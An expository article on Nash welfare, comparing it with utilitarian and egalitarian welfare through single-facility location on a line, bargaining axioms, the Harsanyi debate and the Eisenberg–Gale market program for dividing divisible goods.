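# Nash welfare in facility location and fair resource allocation, and how it differs from utilitarian welfare

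## The two problems and the three ways of adding up welfare

Nash welfare measures how well a group fares under a collective decision by multiplying the members' utilities, which are numbers for how good the outcome is for each member. Utilitarian welfare, the more familiar measure, adds them. Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used the product in 1950 to single out a solution to the bargaining problem, in which the parties must agree on one of several possible deals. Economists and computer scientists have since applied it to many other decisions, mostly because it tends to fall between two extremes. Maximizing the sum can leave one person with nothing if the others gain enough, while the minimum, a third measure, depends only on the utility of the worst-off person.

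Two problems illustrate the difference between adding people's utilities and multiplying them: how to divide a stock of goods among the members of a group, and where on a line to put a facility they will all use.

### Private bundles and shared outcomes

Both problems involve $n$ agents, who may be people, households or firms. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) uses the standard model for goods, in which each agent $i$ has a utility function $u_i$ that assigns a nonnegative number to every bundle of goods from a set $G$ of $m$ goods. An allocation divides $G$ into $n$ bundles $A_1, \dots, A_n$, one per agent, some of them possibly empty. Agent $i$'s utility is $u_i(A_i)$, which does not depend on what the other agents receive.

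Researchers usually assume that valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. This keeps the mathematics manageable but is less realistic, since it rules out goods that are useful only together, such as a left shoe and a right one, and goods that a person needs only one of.

Course seats, housing units and offices are indivisible, so each goes entirely to one agent. Land and machine time are divisible, so an allocation gives each agent $i$ a fraction of each good. The fractions of any one good add up to 1, and half of a good is worth half as much as the whole.

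A public decision, by contrast, gives everyone the same outcome. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) gives the example of a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian, and Bob has the opposite taste. They will eat together, so Alice would gain nothing by changing places with Bob. Envy, the central idea in the fair division of goods, therefore has no clear meaning here, and public decisions need other tests of fairness.

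Private division is a special case of public decision making. Conitzer and colleagues turn each good into an issue with $n$ alternatives of the form "agent $i$ gets it", each worth something to agent $i$ and nothing to anyone else. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar reduction for divisible goods. It treats each of the $n^m$ ways of handing out whole goods as one public alternative and uses a lottery over those alternatives to represent a fractional allocation. A guarantee that holds for all public decisions of the relevant kind therefore holds for goods too. Theorems about goods and theorems about facilities do not automatically carry over to each other, though, because a facility on a line is a special kind of public decision with its own geometry.

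### A facility on a line

Lam, Aziz and Walsh (2023), in *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*, gave the first analysis devoted to the facility location that maximizes Nash welfare. In their model agent $i$ sits at a point $x_i$ between 0 and 1, the facility goes to a point $y$ in the same interval, and the agent's utility is

$$u_i(y) = 1 - |x_i - y|.$$

An agent at the facility has utility 1, and an agent at one end of the interval has utility 0 if the facility is at the other end. The line can represent a street or a river. It can also represent thermostat settings, tax rates or project deadlines, which are among the examples in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025). In each case, every agent has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it. If the interval runs from $a$ to $b$ instead of from 0 to 1, dividing all distances by $b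 - a$ rescales it to the same form.

Most research on facility location minimizes distances rather than maximizing utilities. Distances work just as well as utilities when the objective is a sum or a maximum, but not when it is a product. If one agent is exactly at the facility, that agent's distance is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Every agent's location would therefore minimize the product of distances, wherever the other agents were. The product of utilities avoids this problem, as Walsh points out, because its maximum is never zero. Placing the facility halfway between the two outermost agents already gives every agent a utility of at least 1/2.

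### Sum, minimum and product

Suppose an outcome gives the agents utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Then

- utilitarian welfare is the sum, $u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$;
- egalitarian welfare is the smallest of the $u_i$;
- Nash welfare is the product, $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n$, or its $n$th root, $(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, which is the geometric mean.

When dividing goods among agents with additive valuations, the sum of utilities is easy to maximize by giving each good to the agent who values it most. On the line, total utility equals $n$ minus the total distance that agents travel, so the utilitarian optimum is the median agent's location, which minimizes total distance. Moving the facility away from the median takes it further from at least half of the agents, so total distance cannot fall. (With an even number of agents, any point between the two middle ones is optimal.) The egalitarian optimum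 minimizes the longest distance and lies at the midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost agents. Researchers began studying Nash welfare in facility location relatively late. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes total distance and maximum distance as the two most widely studied objectives in the field.

*A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) describes the Nash objective as a balanced tradeoff between fairness and efficiency. A family of averages gives that phrase a more exact sense. The power mean of order $p$ is

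$$M_p = \left(\frac{u_1^p + \dots + u_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes just as the sum does. As $p$ falls, low utilities weigh more heavily, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity only the lowest one counts. As $p \to 0$, the power mean becomes the geometric mean (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025, *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems*). Nash welfare is therefore at 0 on a scale that has the sum at 1 and the minimum at minus infinity. Justifying the choice of 0 over other values, such as 1/2 or −3, takes separate axioms.

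Taking the $n$th root of the product does not change which outcome is best, since a larger product has a larger root. Taking logarithms does not change it either, so maximizing Nash welfare also means maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, the form that algorithms often use. Authors differ over which quantity they call Nash welfare. Lam and colleagues define it as the product. Walsh, one of those colleagues, defines it as the geometric mean in a later paper. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) uses "Nash welfare" for the root and "Nash product" for the product. The difference matters a great deal when measuring how close a rule comes to the best outcome.

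### Approximation ratios

The approximation ratio of a rule is the worst case, over all inputs, of the optimal welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves. A ratio of 1 means the rule is always optimal, and a ratio of 2 means it always achieves at least half the optimum. Some papers use the reciprocal, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1/2.

Let a rule achieve utilities $u_i$ where the optimum has $u_i^*$, and suppose it falls short by a factor $c$ in the geometric mean. Raising both sides to the power $n$ gives the shortfall in the product:

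$$\frac{(u_1^* \cdots u_n^*)^{1/n}}{(u_1 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}} = c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{u_1^* \cdots u_n^*}{u_1 \cdots u_n} = c^n.$$

With 100 agents, a factor of 1.1 in the geometric mean equals a factor of about 13,800 in the product. The geometric-mean factor is easier to interpret, because cutting every agent's utility by a factor of 1.1 cuts the geometric mean by exactly 1.1. Work on computing allocations of goods generally uses the geometric mean, as *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (2026) does. Work on facility location uses both the product and the geometric mean, and for truthful rules, whether any constant ratio is possible depends on which one is used.

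There are two reasons to settle for less than the optimum. The first is that the optimum can be hard to compute. Finding the allocation of indivisible goods with the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can find it in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The second is that agents may lie. For a single facility on a line, the optimum is comparatively easy to compute, and the approximation ratio mostly measures how much welfare is lost by using a mechanism that gives agents no reason to lie.

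### Mechanisms, and why nobody pays

A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an outcome. For the facility problem it is a function $f$ that takes the reported locations and returns a point in the interval. For goods it takes reported valuations and returns an allocation. A randomized mechanism returns a lottery over outcomes, which agents judge by their expected utility. Three properties come up again and again:

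- A mechanism is anonymous if only the reports matter and not who made them, so that permuting the agents' reported locations leaves the facility where it was.
- An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would help one agent without hurting another. A mechanism is Pareto efficient if it always picks such an outcome.
- A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

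In symbols, with $x_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$, strategyproofness on the line requires

$$|x_i - f(x_i, x_{-i})| \le |x_i - f(x_i', x_{-i})|$$

for every true location $x_i$, every lie $x_i'$ and every $x_{-i}$.

The median passes this test. An agent to the left of the median can move it only by claiming to be to the right of it, and that pushes the facility further away. The midpoint fails the test. With agents at 0 and 1/2, it puts the facility at 1/4, but if the agent at 1/2 claims to be at 1, the facility moves to 1/2 and that agent's utility rises from 3/4 to 1. Lam and colleagues note that with two agents the Nash optimum is also the midpoint, so the same lie works against it. A planner placing a facility on a line can therefore maximize the sum of utilities without giving agents a reason to lie, but can't do the same for the minimum or the product.

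In other settings, a planner can use payments to make honesty each agent's best choice. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, standard in auction theory, does this while maximizing the sum of utilities. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz argue that such payments are often unavailable. Paying agents is unethical in political decisions, illegal in organ donation, and hard to carry out on the internet because of security and banking problems. They propose accepting some loss of welfare to keep agents honest without payments, and measuring that loss by the approximation ratio.

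This can work only where reasonable strategyproof rules exist, and in general they do not. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a deterministic rule can select three or more outcomes and agents may have any preferences, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. *Mechanism Design without Money* (Schummer and Vohra, 2007) studies classes of problems that escape such impossibility results. These include choosing a point on a line when agents have single-peaked preferences, and trading single indivisible goods.

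### Three agents at 0, 0 and 1

Two agents live at 0 and one at 1. A facility at $y$ gives each agent at 0 a utility of $1 - y$ and the agent at 1 a utility of $y$.

The sum is $2(1 - y) + y = 2 - y$, which is largest at $y = 0$. The minimum is the smaller of $1 - y$ and $y$, which is largest at $y = 1/2$. The product is $(1 - y)^2 y$. Its derivative, $(1 - y)(1 - 3y)$, is zero inside the interval only at $y = 1/3$, where the product is largest.

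| Facility at | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 1/3 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 0.529 |
| 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.5 |

All three locations are Pareto efficient, because moving the facility from any of them takes it farther from at least one agent. The choice between them therefore depends on the welfare function. Maximizing the sum favors the majority and leaves the agent at 1 with nothing. Maximizing the minimum gives the same location as if there were only one agent at 0. Maximizing the product gives the lone agent something, but less than the agents at 0 get.

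As the majority grows, the location that maximizes the product of utilities moves further from the one that maximizes the minimum. With $n - 1$ agents at 0 and one at 1, Lam and colleagues show that the Nash location is $1/n$. For a hundred agents that is 0.01, almost the same as the median at 0. Maximizing the minimum still puts the facility at 1/2, which halves the utility 99 people would have at the median in order to help one.

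The table also illustrates the two forms of Nash welfare, the product and the geometric mean. Placing the facility at 1/2 instead of 1/3 lowers the product by a factor of 32/27, or about 1.185, and the geometric mean by the cube root of that factor, about 1.058. At 0 the loss factor is infinite in both forms, because the product and its cube root are both zero.

The Nash location depends on what counts as zero utility, which in this model is a distance equal to the full length of the line. Suppose utility were instead 2 minus the distance, so that everyone had one extra unit wherever the facility went. The median and the midpoint would not move, but the product would become $(2 - y)^2(1 + y)$, which is largest at $y = 0$, so the Nash location would coincide with the utilitarian one.

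## Why multiply utilities instead of adding them

Two people who fail to reach a deal keep what they already have, so the utility each would get without an agreement is a natural zero for measuring gains. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) measured gains from that point and asked how much two rational people of equal bargaining skill should each expect. He set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only the agreement with the largest product of gains meets them all.

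### Four conditions on a bargain

Nash measured utility as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had in their book on game theory, using a person's choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between a used bicycle and a coin toss for a new one or nothing, the utility of the used bicycle is halfway between the utilities of the new one and nothing. Such choices determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit. If $u$ describes a person's preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Setting the utility of "no agreement" to zero fixes $b$, but $a$ remains arbitrary.

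Let $S$ be the set of utility pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that the two can reach by agreeing, together with $(0,0)$. The set is bounded, and it is convex because the parties can always toss a coin between two deals. A solution picks one point of $S$, subject to four conditions:

- Pareto efficiency: no other point of $S$ gives both agents more.
- Symmetry: if swapping the agents' utilities leaves $S$ unchanged, both get the same.
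- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utility function by a positive constant does not change which deal the solution picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the solution of a larger set $T$ lies in a smaller set $S$ inside $T$, it is also the solution of $S$.

The proof is short. Take the point of $S$ where $u_1 u_2$ is largest and rescale each agent's utility so that this point becomes $(1,1)$. No point $v$ of the rescaled set can then have $v_1 + v_2 > 2$. If one did, convexity would put the points just off $(1,1)$ in the direction of $v$ in the set too, and a small step $t$ that way would give the product

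$$\bigl(1 + t(v_1 - 1)\bigr)\bigl(1 + t(v_2 - 1)\bigr) = 1 + t(v_1 + v_2 - 2) + t^2(v_1 - 1)(v_2 - 1),$$

which exceeds 1 when $t$ is small enough. So the whole set lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$, and a large enough square with one side on that line, symmetric between the two agents, will enclose it. In the square, symmetry and efficiency leave only $(1,1)$. The rescaled set is part of the square and contains $(1,1)$, so by independence $(1,1)$ is its solution as well. Undoing the rescaling gives back the point with the largest product.

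Nash illustrated the result with Bill and Jack, who have nine small goods between them and no money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. The largest possible sum is 18, which requires leaving the ball with Bill, because he values it at 2 and Jack values it at 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a product of only 56. But the units are arbitrary, and tripling all of Jack's numbers would make the ball worth 3 to him. Maximizing the sum would then also give Jack the ball, while the trade with the largest product would stay the same.

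If the two can also pay each other, and each values money in proportion to its amount, they should make the trade with the largest total gain and split the profit equally. Maximizing the product then allocates the goods the same way as maximizing the sum, and differs only in that it also determines the payment.

The same solution can be derived without assuming efficiency, one of the four conditions. According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Alvin Roth did this in 1977 by replacing the efficiency condition with the requirement that both parties gain something.

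### From one bargain to a ranking of outcomes

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) turned a theory of what bargainers should expect into a theory of what a planner should choose. They replaced the breakdown of talks with an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone in the society, and set out rationality criteria for ranking all other states. Their function ranks states by the product of people's gains over the origin, so gains are no longer measured from what anyone could threaten to fall back on.

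*Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002) derives the product without a bargaining model. It considers a planner who ranks lists of utilities by a continuous rule that ignores agents' names and ranks a list higher when one agent gains and the others stay the same. It also assumes that an agent who gets the same utility from two outcomes has no influence on the choice between them. With three or more agents, the planner must then be maximizing a sum $\sum_i g(u_i)$ for some increasing function $g$.

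Two further conditions narrow down $g$. First, changing everyone's unit, say from dollars to cents, should not change the ranking of outcomes. This leaves only $u^p$ for positive $p$, $\log u$, and $-u^{p}$ for negative $p$. Second, a lossless transfer of utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one that narrows the gap between them should not make the outcome worse. This is the Pigou–Dalton principle, and it rules out every $p$ above 1. With $p = 2$, utilities of 10 and 0 score 100, but moving 5 from the first agent to the second lowers the score to 50.

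The remaining rules are the power means with $p \le 1$, which run from the sum through the product to the minimum. (Moulin breaks ties in the minimum by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on, a rule called leximin.) The sum, at $p = 1$, is the boundary case of what the transfer principle allows. An extra bit of utility for an agent at level $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{p-1}$, which gives the following exchange rates between an agent at 1 and an agent at 100.

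| $p$ | Measure | Small gains at 100 that offset one equal gain at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 1 |
| 1/2 | | 10 |
| tending to 0 | Product | 100 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 10,000 |
| tending to −∞ | Minimum | No number is enough |

Changing one agent's unit of utility distinguishes $p = 0$ from other values of $p$. When $p \neq 0$, multiplying agent $i$'s utility by $\lambda$ multiplies the term $u_i^p$ by $\lambda^p$, which changes that agent's weight relative to the others. When $p = 0$, the term is a logarithm, so the same change only adds a constant, $\log \lambda$, which cancels when the planner compares two outcomes. Moulin reports that the product is the only collective utility function whose ranking is unaffected by such rescaling. Similarly, the sum is the only one whose ranking stays the same when each agent's zero moves independently.

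The choice between adding and multiplying utilities therefore depends largely on which part of the utility scale the planner trusts. Adding requires everyone's utility to be measured in the same units, but not from a meaningful zero, whereas a planner who multiplies can use different units for different people as long as each person's zero is meaningful.

### Percentage gains and a shared radio

Since the derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$, a small change in an agent's utility counts as a fraction of the agent's current utility. A 1% gain therefore counts the same whoever gets it. Larger changes also count by ratio, so doubling one agent's utility exactly offsets halving another's.

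The preference for narrower gaps follows from the same arithmetic. Let one agent have $a$ and another $b > a$, and move an amount $t$ from the richer to the poorer. The sum stays at $a + b$, while the product becomes

$$(a + t)(b - t) = ab + t(b - a - t),$$

which is larger than before for any $t$ between 0 and $b - a$ and peaks when the two are equal.

Moulin compares the rules in a gym where $n$ people share one radio. Each person likes exactly one of five stations, and station $k$ has $n_k$ fans. The manager can divide the day among the stations in any proportion. Maximizing the sum means playing the most popular station all day. Maximizing the minimum gives each station a fifth of the day, however few fans it has. Maximizing the product means choosing shares $x_k$ to maximize $\sum_k n_k \log x_k$, which gives $x_k = n_k/n$, as if each person controlled an equal slice of the day.

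Some people may enjoy their station far more than others do. A manager who maximizes the sum of utilities may then play only the station of a few enthusiasts, so people can gain by exaggerating their enjoyment. If the manager maximizes the minimum utility instead, understating it helps, because people who get little out of each hour are given more time. Maximizing the product removes both incentives, since multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the largest product. It doesn't prevent other kinds of lies, such as an agent in the facility problem misreporting a location to pull the midpoint closer.

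The radio also illustrates a general guarantee that maximizing the product gives each of the $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of the most that agent could get. Let $u$ be the point with the largest product in a convex set of feasible utilities, and let $v$ be any other feasible point. A small step from $u$ toward $v$ changes the sum of logarithms at the rate $\sum_i (v_i - u_i)/u_i$. Since $u$ maximizes that sum, the rate can't be positive, so $\sum_i v_i/u_i \le n$. If $v$ is the outcome that is best for agent $i$, then $v_i/u_i \le n$, because the other terms are at least zero, and so $u_i \ge v_i/n$. Maximizing the sum of utilities can leave agents with less than this share, as it does the fans of the four less popular stations.

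Maximizing the product can still produce harsh results. In another of Moulin's examples, two people with 20 hours each grow corn, and each needs corn and leisure in equal amounts. When they are equally productive, an even split gives each a utility of 10. Then one of them becomes twice as productive. Maximizing the sum makes that person work longer than before and end up with 6.7, while the other does no work and gets 20. Maximizing the product gives 10 to the more productive person and 15 to the other, so the more productive person gains nothing from the improvement. Of the three rules, only maximizing the minimum utility benefits both, giving each 12.

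### Where zero lies

Utility from goods is naturally zero at the empty bundle, but a facility has no such natural zero, and Moulin offers two ways to set it. One is the utility used so far, $1 - |x_i - y|$, which is zero when the facility is the full length of the line away from the agent. The other is zero when the facility is at the agent's worst possible location, which is only half the line's length away for an agent in the middle.

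If one agent is at 0 and another is at 1/2, the agent at 0 has utility $1 - y$ under both definitions. For $y$ between 0 and 1/2, the agent at 1/2 has utility $1/2 + y$ under the first definition and $y$ under the second, so the definitions differ only by a shift of 1/2 in this agent's zero point. The product changes from $(1 - y)(1/2 + y)$, which is largest at $y = 1/4$, to $(1 - y)y$, which is largest at $y = 1/2$. The facility therefore moves from halfway between the agents to the second agent's location. Total utility falls by 1/2 wherever the facility is, so any point between the agents maximizes the sum under both definitions.

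In negotiations, the same sensitivity favors whoever has the better outside offer. Two people whose utility is money, and who get nothing if they disagree, split $10 equally. If one has an outside offer worth $4, the product becomes $(x - 4)(10 - x)$, where $x$ is that person's share, which rises to $7. This is a plausible forecast of how people bargain but a much less plausible standard of fairness, since the outside offer may come from inherited wealth or from a readiness to do harm. Nakamura and Kaneko's origin avoids the problem only if people can agree on which state is the origin.

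The product also cannot distinguish between outcomes that give anyone zero utility. Utilities of $(0, 100, 100)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ both have a product of zero, although nobody prefers the second outcome. This is a problem when every option leaves someone with zero utility. In one of Moulin's examples, five people must choose one of six software programs, each of which runs on only some of their machines. Two of the five get zero utility if the program does not run for them, and no program runs for both. All six products are therefore zero, while the sum and leximin each still rank the programs. Researchers working on indivisible goods modify the rule by first maximizing the number of agents with positive utility, then maximizing the product of those agents' utilities.

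### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Nash defended independence by imagining two people who regard some deal as fair when all of $T$ is open to them. They should be willing to agree in advance to give up deals they would not have chosen anyway, which reduces $T$ to $S$ without changing the bargain. The usual objection is that the discarded deals may have strengthened one party's position. As Nakamura (2025) puts it in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, the condition requires the same choice even when shrinking the set has shifted the balance of power.

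Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. They replaced independence with a form of monotonicity. If the feasible set grows so that agent 2 can get more at every level of utility for agent 1, and agent 1's maximum stays the same, then agent 2 should not end up worse off. Their solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum possible utility.

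Maximizing the product fails this test. Let the feasible set have corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(3/4, 3/4)$ and $(0,1)$, so that the product is largest at $(3/4, 3/4)$. Now add the point $(1, 0.7)$ and all lotteries over it and the existing points. For each positive utility agent 1 can have, the most agent 2 can get has risen. But the product is now largest at $(1, 0.7)$, so agent 2's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both agents rise to about 0.77.

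Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution has a drawback too. In Moulin's example, Ann and Bob share 10 grams of vitamin X and 10 grams of vitamin Y, which both of them convert equally well into a compound they need. The fair outcome gives each of them 10 units of the compound. Bob then turns out to get only half as much from vitamin Y. They can still have 10 units each if Ann takes all of Y and Bob takes all of X, and this division still maximizes the product of their utilities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives Ann 11.4 units and Bob 8.6, because the most Bob could get is now lower. If the compound meets a medical need, it is hard to defend giving Bob less because he absorbs a vitamin badly.

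*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the other standard conditions. Nakamura weakens independence so that it applies only when all parties have the same maximum utility, both before and after the set shrinks. The remaining rules maximize weighted products of rescaled utilities and include the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as extreme cases.

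Independence does not help decide between the product and the sum, because a planner who maximizes any fixed function of utilities satisfies it. An outcome that scores highest in a large set also scores highest in every smaller set that contains it. Nakamura makes the same point and adds that scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom once a welfare function is given from outside. The sum also meets the efficiency condition and treats agents alike, so scale invariance is the only one of the four conditions that separates it from the product.

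### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The strongest argument for adding utilities is a theorem from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As stated in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it has three premises. First, each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its results. Second, the overall ranking, of what is better for the group, obeys the same theory. Third, if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This third premise is called ex ante Pareto. Together, the premises imply that the overall ranking orders gambles by the sum of people's utilities, provided the units are chosen suitably.

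Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof whose central step fits in a few lines. Write $V(a, b)$ for the overall value of giving Ann utility $a$ and Bob utility $b$, with $V(0,0) = 0$, and compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives $(a, b)$ and tails gives $(0,0)$. In the other, heads gives $(a, 0)$ and tails gives $(0, b)$. Ann has a half chance of $a$ either way, and Bob has a half chance of $b$, so the tosses are equally good for both and therefore equally good overall:

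$$\tfrac12 V(a,b) = \tfrac12 V(a,0) + \tfrac12 V(0,b).$$

Hence $V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b)$. When Bob is at 0 for certain, the overall ranking has to match Ann's, so $V(a,0)$ is a constant times $a$. By the same reasoning, $V(0,b)$ is a constant times $b$. $V$ is therefore a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, and if Ann's and Bob's well-being are comparable, impartiality makes the weights equal.

Anyone who multiplies must give up one of the premises. For example, two people might face a choice between a sure outcome of 4 each and a coin toss between $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. The toss has an expected utility of 5 for each person, so both prefer it. A planner who computes the product for each result and then averages gets 16 for the sure outcome and 0 for the toss, and so chooses the sure outcome against both people's preferences. A planner who multiplies expected utilities gets 25 for the toss and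 agrees with them. But that planner scores each of the toss's two results at 0, and under expected utility theory a gamble can't be better than all of its results.

Defenders of the product can accept this last consequence. Tossing a coin for a prize that only one person can have seems fairer than simply giving it to someone, and the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi on similar grounds in 1967. Greaves also notes doubts about ex ante Pareto, especially among people who think equality is valuable in itself. These are serious replies, but they require rejecting premises that look harmless before one sees what they imply.

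When utilities are measured in a known unit, such as years of life, multiplying them can mean giving up a large total gain. Suppose one patient has 2 years to live and nine others have 50 years each. A change in treatment would cost the first patient 1 year and give each of the others 4 more. Total life would rise by 35 years, but the product would change by a factor of $\tfrac12 \times 1.08^9 \approx 0.9995$, so a planner who multiplies would turn down 36 years of life for nine people to save one year for the tenth. If the first patient would lose both years, the planner would reject the change however much the others gained. Moulin generally presents the product as a sensible compromise, but sides with the sum in a similar case, where several boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one. With 90 people in one boat and 10 in another, maximizing the product of everyone's chances of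 survival means going to the larger boat with probability 0.9. This saves 82 people on average, compared with 90 if the rescuer always goes to the larger boat.

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it establishes utilitarianism, calling it "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). The utilities in it describe choices among gambles and may not be proportional to how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if utility is a concave function of well-being, so that people are cautious about risking their well-being, then adding utilities gives priority to the worse off. If that function is the logarithm, the sum of utilities is the sum of the logarithms of well-being, which is Nash welfare with well-being as its input. Someone with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between keeping their present well-being and a coin toss that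 either doubles or halves it.

Harsanyi's premises are thus compatible with multiplying levels of well-being, for people with one particular attitude to risk, but not with multiplying von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which is what Nash did. Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen on other grounds, arguing that "well-being" did not refer to any one exact quantity before decision theory, so it is legitimate to define one using choices under risk.

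### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The best reply in favor of multiplying is that the sum may not be well defined. Ann's choices among gambles show how she ranks differences between her own outcomes, but not whether one unit on her scale equals one unit on Bob's. Without that comparison, the outcome with the largest total depends on an arbitrary choice of units, as it did with Bill and Jack. A planner who multiplies doesn't need to know how the units compare. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that suitable units exist once an overall ranking is given, but a planner who has only the individual rankings still has to find them.

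Multiplying utilities ignores the units they are measured in, and whether that is an advantage depends on the case. When utility is a number of years of life or a distance to a bus stop, the units are already common, and ignoring them throws away information. If music means a great deal to one person in the gym and almost nothing to another, the product gives both the same influence, which is useful if the manager can't tell who is exaggerating but a drawback if the manager can. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that comparisons of utility between people are possible in practice and that questions of distribution can't be settled without them. Multiplying still involves some comparison between people, because it treats zero utility as equally dire for everyone.

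A planner can add utilities without comparing people's units by first rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that person could get. But this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a third option can change how two others rank. Suppose option X gives Ann 6 and Bob 10, and option Y gives Ann 10 and Bob 5. After rescaling, X scores $0.6 + 1 = 1.6$ and Y scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so the planner chooses X. If a third option would give Ann 0 and Bob 20, Bob's utilities for X and Y count for half as much. X then scores 1.1 and Y scores 1.25, so the planner switches to Y, even though the new option scores only 1. The product of the original utilities is 60 for X and 50 for Y with or without the third option, so multiplying ranks X above Y in both cases.

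## Dividing divisible goods

When goods are divisible, an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is also one that agents could reach by buying goods in a market where everyone has the same budget. Maximizing the product of utilities also gives its prices and budgets, so nobody has to design the market. These prices and budgets make it easy to see why the allocation is fair.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

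Let $v_{ij}$ be the value that agent $i$ puts on the whole of good $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the fraction of it that agent $i$ receives. With additive valuations, maximizing Nash welfare means solving

$$\max \sum_i \log u_i \quad\text{where}\quad u_i = \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every good } j, \qquad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Economists call this the Eisenberg–Gale program, after a 1959 paper by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale on horse racing. As *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) recounts, they wanted to combine bettors' differing beliefs about which horse would win. In pari-mutuel betting, those who backed the winner split the whole pot in proportion to their bets. A bet on a horse therefore buys a share of the pot, payable if that horse wins. The horses correspond to goods, the bettors' probabilities to values, and the total money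 bet on a horse to its price. Bettors with more money have more influence on the odds, so Eisenberg and Gale weight each bettor's logarithm by that bettor's budget. Dropping the weights is equivalent to giving everyone a budget of 1.

To find the prices, suppose that each agent values at least one good and that at least one agent values each good. At the optimum, a little more of good $j$ for agent $i$ would raise the sum of logarithms at the rate $v_{ij}/u_i$. Let $p_j$ be the highest such rate among all the agents. An agent who holds some of good $j$ must have exactly this rate, since otherwise moving a sliver of the good to an agent with a higher rate would raise the objective. So

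$$\frac{v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \quad\text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

Now read $p_j$ as the price of good $j$. The condition rearranges to $v_{ij}/p_j \le u_i$, so no good offers agent $i$ more than $u_i$ in value per unit of money, and every good that the agent receives offers exactly that much. The agent's bundle costs

$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = \sum_j \frac{v_{ij}x_{ij}}{u_i} = \frac{u_i}{u_i} = 1.$$

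Every agent spends exactly 1 and buys only the goods that give it the best value for money, and together the agents buy everything. This is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Conversely, because the objective is concave, any allocation and prices that meet these conditions solve the program.

No agent envies another, because agent $i$ values any bundle at no more than $u_i$ times its price, and every other agent's bundle costs 1. The goods together cost $n$, the sum of the budgets, so agent $i$ values all of them at no more than $nu_i$ and therefore gets at least $1/n$ of that value. This guarantee, which the gym members had with their radio, is called proportionality in work on fair division. It extends to groups, because if $k$ agents left with $k/n$ of every good, their share would cost $k$, which is not enough to make all of them better off. The allocation is also Pareto efficient,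 since helping one agent without hurting another would raise the product.

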